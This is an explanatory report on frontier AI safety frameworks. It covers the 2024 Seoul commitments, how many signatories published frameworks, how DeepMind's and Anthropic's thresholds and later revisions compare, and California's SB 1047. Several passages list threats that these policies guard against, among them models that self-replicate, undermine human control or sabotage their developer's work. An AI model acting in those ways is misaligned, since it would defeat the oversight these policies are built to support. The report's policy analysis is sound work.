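# Frontier AI safety frameworks in 2024 and the Seoul commitments

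## What the sixteen companies promised in Seoul, and who delivered

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its most advanced models. "Frontier AI" means general-purpose models that match or exceed the best models of the day. The companies worry mostly about models that could help someone build a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks, or take over AI research and speed it up. A few began publishing such policies voluntarily in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish one by February 2025. Ten had done so by December 2025.

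### Origins in 2023

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that in 2023 it introduced the idea of tying a company's precautions to what its models can measurably do. A developer may not know when a model will become dangerous, but it can write down in advance what sign it will look for and how it will respond.

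A company worried about biological weapons first chooses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection. The threshold might be the point at which a model gives significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who is trying to make such a weapon (Anthropic uses a threshold close to this). The company then runs evaluations, which test whether a model has that ability or is getting close to it. In one kind of test, novices work on a task with the model's help, and the testers compare their results with those of novices who have only ordinary sources.

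If the results come near the threshold, the company has to put stronger safeguards in place before it continues, and it stops if it cannot get adequate ones ready. Some safeguards limit misuse of a released model, for instance by blocking certain requests or restricting who gets access. Others protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters.

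Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a term people later used loosely for any company's version. In November the British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and in December OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. The Seoul commitments were modelled on these three documents, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation.

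### The text of 21 May 2024

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the summit's first day. Nine of the signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. Samsung Electronics and Naver signed from South Korea, Mistral AI from France and Cohere from Canada. The Chinese company Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, also signed, giving the commitments a wider reach than earlier pledges had.

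Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In its press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the British government said this applied to companies that had "not done so already". Three had, so the promise required thirteen new frameworks.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, has eight numbered paragraphs. Put as duties, they come to this:

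- Paragraph I: assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover the model's abilities, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work.
- Paragraph II: set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless safeguards reduce it, and check how close each model is to them. The company should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
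- Paragraph III: explain how it will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
- Paragraph IV: lay down what happens when a model reaches a threshold. The company may carry on only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.
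- Paragraph V: keep investing in the ability to do all of this, and take account of new standards and science.
- Paragraph VI: assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company to honour paragraphs I to V.
- Paragraph VII: report publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. More detailed information should still go to trusted parties such as the home government.
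- Paragraph VIII: explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The companies also affirmed existing good practices, including red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), protection against insider threats, and tools that let users recognise AI-generated audio and images.

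Paragraph IV is the strongest commitment. In the press release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, highlighted the companies' commitment to halt models that present extreme risks. But a company could comply with the text and give up very little. Each company sets its own thresholds, and its own staff judge whether a model has crossed them. The text requires that it "should be possible to assess" whether a threshold has been breached, but it fixes no level of risk, so two companies could both comply with very different thresholds. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. A company could satisfy paragraph VIII by explaining that it involves no outsiders.

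The commitments cover only frontier models, so a company whose models lag behind the best could argue that it has none. Companies may also change their approaches, which "may evolve", provided that they publish the changes with reasons. Anthropic has revised its RSP often. METR lists nine versions up to November 2026, five of them from 2026.

There was a reasonable case for leaving so much open. Methods for measuring dangerous abilities were new in 2024, and a detailed standard might soon have become outdated. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the company particularly welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science. The lack of enforcement is harder to defend on those grounds. The commitments were voluntary, with no inspector, no penalty and no procedure for a missed deadline. Bengio said at the time that regulation would "obviously" have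 to accompany them.

### Counting the frameworks

The British government's page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that four more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, days before the deadline: Magic, a start-up that builds coding models; the chip maker NVIDIA; and the Chinese developers 01.AI and Minimax. That makes twenty signatories, but the original sixteen and the later four need separate counts.

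METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, gave the following picture in December 2025.

| Company | Document | First published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | early February 2025 |
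| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | early 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | draft dated 20 February 2025; later version 20 August 2025 |
| IBM | Summary of its existing AI governance practices | narrower document |
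| Samsung | Safety framework for on-device AI | narrower document |
| Mistral, Inflection, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None | – |
| *Later signatories:* Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | by March 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | by March 2025 |
| 01.AI, Minimax | None | – |

Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework, two (IBM and Samsung) had published something narrower, and four had published nothing. Two of the four companies that joined later had also published frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not, which matches this count if IBM and Samsung are included among the eight. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

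Three of the ten frameworks already existed when the companies signed, so a fairer measure of what Seoul achieved is that seven of the remaining thirteen companies published one. Six of those seven did so in early 2025, close to the deadline, which suggests that it had some effect, though a few might well have published anyway.

Only about five companies could have had frameworks at the end of 2024, because the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second key update, found that the number more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is consistent with this, with Naver's framework under 2024 and those of Amazon and G42 under 2025. Accounts that say twelve of the sixteen had published by December 2024 are therefore wrong about the date. They are also wrong about the companies, since METR's twelve include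 Magic and NVIDIA, which were not among the sixteen.

No signatory that missed the deadline had published a framework by December 2025. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies, and METR counted the same twelve in December. Several companies revised their frameworks in between.

### What the documents cover

A company can publish a framework and still leave out much of what it promised. METR compared all twelve frameworks in December 2025. The ten from original signatories all describe safeguards for released models. Eight of them set capability thresholds; Naver's and Cohere's do not. All but Cohere's give conditions for halting a model's release. Only those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft give conditions for halting development, and these six are also the only ones of the ten with all four elements.

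Six out of sixteen is harsher than the Seoul text strictly supports. Companies may define thresholds by estimates of risk or by other factors instead of capabilities, so a framework without capability thresholds does not automatically break paragraph II. METR also recorded only whether an element was present, so a vague condition for halting counts the same as a precise one.

Cohere's framework most clearly fails to match a promise about severe risks. It concentrates on harms to the company's business customers, such as malware, insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, had signaled this focus in the press release, where he listed misinformation, data security and bias among "the most pressing concerns" and did not mention thresholds.

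xAI moved the other way, for the most part. In March 2025 METR found neither accountability measures nor a condition for halting release in the company's draft. By December, with the August version in hand, it found both, although it no longer counted xAI among the companies that say when and how often they will run evaluations.

Some frameworks also contain conditions that paragraph IV does not. Meta promised security for its highest-risk models only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Google wrote in its February 2025 revision that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. A company that makes its safeguards conditional on cost or on its rivals promises less than the Seoul text, which commits it not to proceed when it cannot keep risk below the threshold, whatever its competitors are doing. *Evaluating AI Providers'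 Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies leave themselves similar latitude, using phrases like "may consider" even for major steps such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final decision.

Within days of the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, published the first outside check, a Seoul Commitment Tracker that graded the sixteen original signatories. It announced on 19 February that ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Mistral, which had published nothing, and Meta, which had published a framework two weeks earlier, so they are not the same ten companies that METR counted as having published frameworks. The grades were one small organisation's judgement, but its complaint that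 the risk thresholds were vague, even at OpenAI and Microsoft, matches what Stelling and colleagues later found with a more elaborate method.

### Mistral and Zhipu in 2026

There is no sign that either Mistral or Zhipu had published a safety framework by November 2026. The missing frameworks are harder to dismiss than they were in 2024, when both companies could be regarded as followers. Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the weights. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. Zhipu could still argue that the Seoul definition did not cover GLM-5.2 because the best closed models were ahead. But a developer of open-weight models needs a threshold fixed in advance more than most developers do, because it cannot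 take back weights it has released.

Both companies have done part of what a framework would require, one model at a time. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks and held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Mistral took a similar approach with Mistral Large 4, opening a preview on 6 October 2026. It planned to have cybersecurity specialists and state authorities red-team the model before it released the weights at the end of the month. Mistral advertises the model's ability to reproduce real software vulnerabilities, which several closed models refuse to do, as an advantage for defenders.

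These were real precautions, and signatories committed to this kind of testing in paragraph I. But outsiders cannot know what test result would have led either company to withhold the weights, which signatories were meant to settle beforehand under paragraphs II and IV.

Mistral has since signed a further pledge, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Nine companies and nine governments signed it on 9 November, and it cites the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. Of the original sixteen companies, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. The developers promise to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration does not renew the duty to publish a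 framework, and it sets no new deadline for the companies that missed the Seoul one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google, Meta and China did not sign, and that the signatories agreed on no shared limits for risk.

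## Writing a framework: Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Anthropic in October 2024

Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote quite different safety frameworks in 2024, with different thresholds and different rules for stopping work on a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was a first attempt, about six pages long. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, called it exploratory and aimed to have it fully working by early 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in force from 15 October, is much more specific and replaced a policy the company had followed for a year.

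### Choosing the thresholds

DeepMind's staff looked for the main ways a model could cause severe harm in a given field, then asked what minimum abilities it would need. That gave them seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), DeepMind's name for capability thresholds, in four fields:

- **Autonomy** (one CCL): the model can acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.
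- **Biosecurity** (two): the model significantly helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat, or helps an expert develop a new one.
- **Cybersecurity** (two): the model can fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations, or enables an amateur to carry out severe attacks, for instance on critical national infrastructure.
- **Machine learning R&D** (two): the model could greatly speed up AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, or could automate all of it at a fraction of the labour cost.

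Anthropic set only two thresholds. A model would cross the first if it significantly helped people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. To judge this, the company would compare what attackers with money and up to a year could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Fixing the baseline at 2023 matters because, if it moved, each new model might look like a small addition to tools that people already had.

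Anthropic listed cyber operations only among the abilities it would investigate, because it did not yet know where to set a threshold and thought the same abilities might help defenders.

The other threshold, for autonomous AI research, would be crossed by a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic defined that acceleration in terms of effective compute, which measures gains from more computation and better algorithms on a single scale. If a new model performs as well as an older one would have with four times the training computation, its effective compute is four times higher.

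Anthropic estimated the yearly growth between 2018 and early 2024 by multiplying three factors: 4.2 for training computation, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training run.

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Dramatic acceleration meant two years of such progress in one year. Growth compounds, so the yearly factor has to go in twice:

35 × 35 = 1,225

Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000, which makes little difference because a 1,000-fold increase still amounts to 1.94 years of progress at the old rate. The inputs matter more. Anthropic called the factor of 3 an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. A factor of 2 would put the threshold at about 550-fold, and a factor of 4 would put it at about 2,200-fold.

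It is unclear whether DeepMind's lower R&D threshold was more or less cautious than Anthropic's. DeepMind's was a tripling of algorithmic progress, which is only part of the overall progress that Anthropic's threshold would double. On Anthropic's figures, tripling the pace of the 2.8 factor alone would produce about 280-fold growth in a year, well short of Anthropic's threshold. If improvements after training also count as algorithmic, growth would be about 2,500-fold, well above the threshold.

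### Deciding when to test

Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time their effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress (fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model after its main training run). Because a model could keep improving between rounds of testing, the company planned to set a warning threshold somewhat below each critical capability level (CCL).

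Anthropic required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. It used calendar time for those improvements because it had no way to measure them directly. At the 35-fold yearly rate, effective compute reaches Anthropic's fourfold threshold in a little under five months and DeepMind's sixfold threshold in about six. Anthropic's schedule therefore required earlier testing of new, larger models, while DeepMind's required earlier testing of improvements to existing ones.

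Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) that a sixfold gap between tests was too wide, and pointed out that OpenAI had promised to test at every doubling. The wider the gap, the more a company relies on dangerous abilities growing smoothly with scale.

Anthropic also required staff doing full testing to map the likely routes to harm, run tests, make a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities, and forecast how far it might improve before the next round. They had to test versions without safety training, in case attackers stole the weights or got around the safeguards. If they could not make a convincing case that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it. This default, which DeepMind's framework lacked, is probably the best feature of Anthropic's policy, because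 inconclusive tests lead to stronger safeguards.

### Matching safeguards to thresholds

Google DeepMind described five levels of security for model weights and four levels of safeguards for deployment.

| Level | Security | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standard industry controls | Standard safety training and filters |
| 1 | Tighter access lists; development models kept apart from those in production | The full range of usual safeguards, aimed at the dangerous ability, with periodic red-teaming |
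| 2 | Outside the core research team, nobody can reach the weights alone, with some exceptions | Release only after red-teaming shows that the safeguards meet a target |
| 3 | Developers with sole access must use hardened workstations | High confidence that nobody can reach the ability at all; how to do this was an open research problem |
| 4 | People generally cannot reach the weights, even jointly | – |

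The numbers in the two columns are independent of each other and of the numbers in the CCLs' names. DeepMind left it to future work to decide which levels a model would need once it reached a given CCL. For example, it listed measures it might take for a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons, but did not specify which ones it would take.

Anthropic did tie its capability thresholds to specific safeguards. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are numbered sets of safeguards, and all its models were then under ASL-2. A model that crossed the CBRN threshold would need the ASL-3 standards for both security and deployment. One that crossed the AI research threshold would need at least ASL-3 security, and probably more.

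ASL-3 security had to protect model weights against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but not against states that specifically target the company. Anthropic expected this to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. For deployment, red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help, though Anthropic did not say what result would count as passing. Anthropic also promised to check that a model did not need ASL-4 before releasing it under ASL-3, but it had not yet defined ASL-4.

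### Deciding whether to stop

If a model set off the alarm before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause further deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Either way, it aimed to ensure that no model reached a CCL without adequate protection. Mowshowitz described this as a promise to halt, but the "or" allowed DeepMind to continue with closer monitoring. That may be sensible when the alarm goes off well before a model becomes dangerous, but DeepMind did not say when closer monitoring would no longer be enough.

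Anthropic bases its decisions on two documents: a Capability Report, in which staff argue that a model is far enough from the thresholds, and a Safeguards Report, in which they argue that the company has met the ASL-3 standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, before going ahead, but do not need approval from either. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024).

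If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the two officers could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place. The company expected to need these stronger steps only rarely.

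The main exception is in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. Its reasoning is that its model would then add little to the danger. If it lowered them, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

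Both documents meet most of paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, under which companies set thresholds and check models against them. Under paragraph IV, companies also set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. DeepMind's first version, published before the Seoul text existed, contains little on this. Anthropic's framework comes much closer, but its footnote makes an exception for the conduct of rivals, and paragraph IV has no such exception.

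### What Anthropic changed, and why

Most of Anthropic's changes gave it more flexibility. Under the 2023 policy, early signs that a model could replicate itself and survive on its own triggered ASL-3. Anthropic replaced this trigger with a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it would lead to more testing and preparation, but not automatically to stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer thought these abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3. DeepMind had made a similar ability one of its seven CCLs five months earlier.

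Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with an affirmative case for safety. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also replaced detailed lists of safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards must achieve, so that it could adapt them. It dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between current models and the thresholds because the science was not mature enough to determine the right margin. Full testing moved from every three months to every six because, the company said, the old schedule favoured frequent tests over thorough ones.

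The revision was stricter in some respects. It added the AI research threshold, and Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it had followed its own procedures.

On its policy updates page, Anthropic admitted four lapses from the first year:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required it to.
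- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- It had not designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The late tests are the least worrying, since the company used the extra days to improve them. The missing techniques matter more, because a model can look safer than it is if testers don't get its best performance out of it. Anthropic said it had begun to track such gaps, but it dealt with the lateness and the missing margin partly by relaxing the rules it had broken.

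### Criticism and replies

Zach Stein-Perlman's *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* (2024) appeared shortly before the Seoul summit. He observed that DeepMind often used the word "aim" but never used "commit". He thought the framework was too imprecise to commit to anyway, since DeepMind had not tied specific safeguards to test results. He found the thresholds high, but conceded that nobody could call them too high without knowing what safeguards would apply below them. Mowshowitz agreed that the document was weak, but thought any framework was far better than none.

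A senior DeepMind employee replied under Stein-Perlman's post. He wrote that the company wanted to try the framework and fix problems before committing to it, and that it was already running such tests, with results in its Gemini 1.5 report. He said the three-month interval also covered improvements after a model's release, and that "deployment" meant external release unless otherwise stated.

That last answer exposed a gap, because a model that speeds up AI research could be dangerous while only the company's own staff are using it. The staff member accepted that the deployment safeguards addressed only misuse, and said DeepMind had started with misuse because it seemed likely to come first.

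Another participant thought Stein-Perlman was too generous to Anthropic compared with OpenAI. The participant argued that OpenAI had at least published thresholds for the most dangerous models, however poor, while Anthropic had avoided criticism by leaving ASL-4 blank. Anthropic still left it blank in its October revision.

When that revision came out, one critic objected that it had replaced fixed tests with the judgement of the chief executive, who has a strong commercial reason to release models. Another reader pointed out that the 2023 policy had not fully specified its tests either. He also read the new procedure as giving the chief executive only a veto, because staff must first argue that the model is safe. The critic then withdrew both objections.

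The critic was right to withdraw the first objection. It is less clear that the second should have been withdrawn, since the policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "the ultimate determination" and does not explicitly bar them from overruling a more cautious team. The critic also maintained that the old policy was at least meant to have objective triggers, such as a model passing half of a set of autonomy tasks, while the new one had none. That objection seems sound.

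### DeepMind's later versions

On 4 February 2025, days before the Seoul deadline, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) filled the largest gap by recommending a security level for each misuse threshold, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. In September, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which Mowshowitz had noticed was missing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) introduced Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026 to cover significant risks below the severe ones.

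| | May 2024 | February 2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to test | Every 6x in effective compute and three months of fine-tuning | "Regularly" | Before first release, then after material gains in ability | Before first release, then after gains that could undermine the earlier risk judgement |
| Threshold for faster AI research | For example, 3x the pace of algorithmic progress | For example, 2x the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | Unchanged |
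| Security at the biological or CBRN threshold | Undecided | RAND level 2 | RAND level 2 | Level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers |
| Self-replication threshold | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI that undermines human control | Future work | Two thresholds, with automated monitoring at the first | The same two, as illustrations only | One tracked level, with rules for accepting the risk |
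| Putting work on hold | Hold, or additional protocols | Response plan "may involve" a hold | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The loss of the hold matters less than it appears to in the table, because both later versions still restrict models that reach a CCL. Such a model needs internal approval of a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release, and adequate security before further development. In September 2025 DeepMind extended the safety case to large internal deployments of models that cross an AI research threshold, which largely addressed the complaint about internal use.

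But Google DeepMind decides for itself what is adequate. It may accept security that only matches what others apply to similar models, and it may count a release as adding little risk if a comparable model with weaker safeguards is already public. In 2025 it named three internal councils that would review its response plans, but by April 2026 it referred only to "the appropriate governance function". An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the update an improvement overall but found the governance section thin and external accountability limited.

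### Anthropic's later versions

Anthropic made only small changes in 2025. In March it split the AI research threshold into two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating research. By 10 February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that it was increasingly hard to confidently rule out that its models had crossed the entry-level threshold, though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not.

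Two weeks later, Anthropic published a complete rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to follow them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

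Its argument is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The 2024 footnote relied on similar reasoning, but only for an exception. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account by an Anthropic employee, acknowledges a move away from "hard commitments" but notes that the company could always revise its policy.

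The argument is serious, but any developer could use it, and if all of them did, none would ever have to stop. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the unconditional promise before a rival's actions had forced it to decide. The remaining commitment falls short of Seoul's paragraph IV for the same reason the footnote did, but the shortfall now applies to the whole policy.

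In exchange, outsiders get more information. Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months, with some outside review, on the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. It also said it would maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes.

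Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, no longer includes the 2024 threshold for a model that could do the job of one entry-level researcher. It keeps the threshold of doubling the rate of progress, which means squaring the normal yearly increase. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase, the threshold is about 81-fold. The alternative test is now whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A separate threshold, which may apply earlier, covers models that could sabotage the company's work.

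## Turning a company policy into law: California's SB 1047

A company can rewrite its own safety framework at any time, as Anthropic did in February 2026. In August 2024 California's legislature tried to make such policies legally enforceable by passing SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write, publish and follow a safety plan, and would have allowed the state's Attorney General to sue those that did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Parts of the bill have since become law in California, New York and Illinois.

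### Which models and harms the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations) and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, counted as the developer of a new one. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of 10^26 operations, so the bill mainly concerned models that did not exist yet.

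The bill's duties centred on four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a human did it;
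- other harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the dangerous information elsewhere. But that exception did not apply to information from other models large enough for the bill to cover, so a company could not defend itself by pointing out that a rival's large model gave the same help. Google DeepMind's framework has left room for such an argument since 2025.

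### What the plan had to contain

The bill required a developer to write a safety and security protocol, its counterpart of a safety framework, before it began training a model. The protocol had to describe protections that would satisfy the developer's duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to explain how the developer would test the model, how the tests accounted for later modifications, when the developer would shut the model down, and how it could change the protocol. The requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them.

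| Duty | Voluntary frameworks in 2024 | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Write a plan | Promised at Seoul | Compulsory before training |
| Follow it | The company's own promise | Compulsory; a senior officer signs a yearly statement of compliance |
| Test | The company chooses tests and timing | The company chooses tests, but must assess the model before release and keep records that let others repeat the tests |
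| Safeguards | Tied to the company's own thresholds | Reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable |
| Shutdown | Seoul: no development or deployment if risk stays above the threshold | Ability to halt training and every copy under the developer's control |
| Audit | Anthropic only promised an outside review in October 2024 | Independent audit every year from 2026 |
| Publication | Public, with exceptions for secrets | Redacted plan and audit report public; full versions open to the Attorney General |
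| Penalties | None | Fines, damages and court orders |

Wiener said in the press release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". That fairly describes the plan, the tests, the safeguards and publication, but it does not show that he copied them from company policies. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that he had published a detailed outline in September 2023. The press report he cites for it is dated six days before Anthropic released the first RSP. He introduced the full bill three months before the Seoul commitments.

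Several of the bill's provisions went well beyond what companies had promised: compulsory audits, penalties, a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a requirement that cloud companies check the identity of customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model.

The bill relied on a single legal standard, unreasonable risk, and did not require capability thresholds, which are the core of most company frameworks. A company that set its own threshold too high could therefore have followed its plan and still broken the law.

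### Should the state act before harm occurs?

The June version of the bill gave the state a large role before any harm occurred. Developers would have to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk. A new Frontier Model Division would review their yearly certifications, and from 2028 no developer could release a covered model without a certificate from an accredited auditor.

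On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it did not support the bill in that form. It called the plans in the bill "broadly similar in spirit" to its own RSP and the frameworks promised at Seoul, and it wanted the law to require them. But it thought the state was likely to be wrong about what they should contain. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the RSP, yet the first product launch under it exposed many ambiguities.

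Anthropic proposed that companies decide what goes into their plans. Before any harm occurred, the state would mostly enforce honesty by requiring each company to publish its plan and not misrepresent whether it was following it. If a poor plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that developers differ from laptop makers, whom courts would not hold responsible for a terrorist's plans, because developers can train a model to refuse to help.

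This approach uses what companies know about their own models, and it lets the rules improve as the science does. But it works only if the prospect of a lawsuit changes what companies do beforehand. Damages cannot undo mass casualties, and a company might be unable to pay them. The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener liked the "bulk" of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurs.

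The final text met some of Anthropic's requests and rejected others.

| Anthropic's request in July | Final text |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Partly met: the main fines require harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General can seek a court order over any breach |
| Count the quality of the plan when judging reasonable care | Met |
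| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, though another agency took over some of its powers |
| Drop rules on uniform prices for computing and models | Met |
| Remove references to perjury | Met |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Not met |
| Narrow the whistleblower rules and leave out contractors | Not met |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Not met |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | Not met |

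On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original". Anthropic believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but was not certain. Its main remaining worries were the court orders and a state agency's power to issue binding rules for auditors.

The result was a compromise between the two approaches. A developer still could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if no one had been hurt. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good its plan was, whether it had followed the plan, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The last factor would reward a company for doing better than its rivals, but would put little pressure on it if all of them had weak plans.

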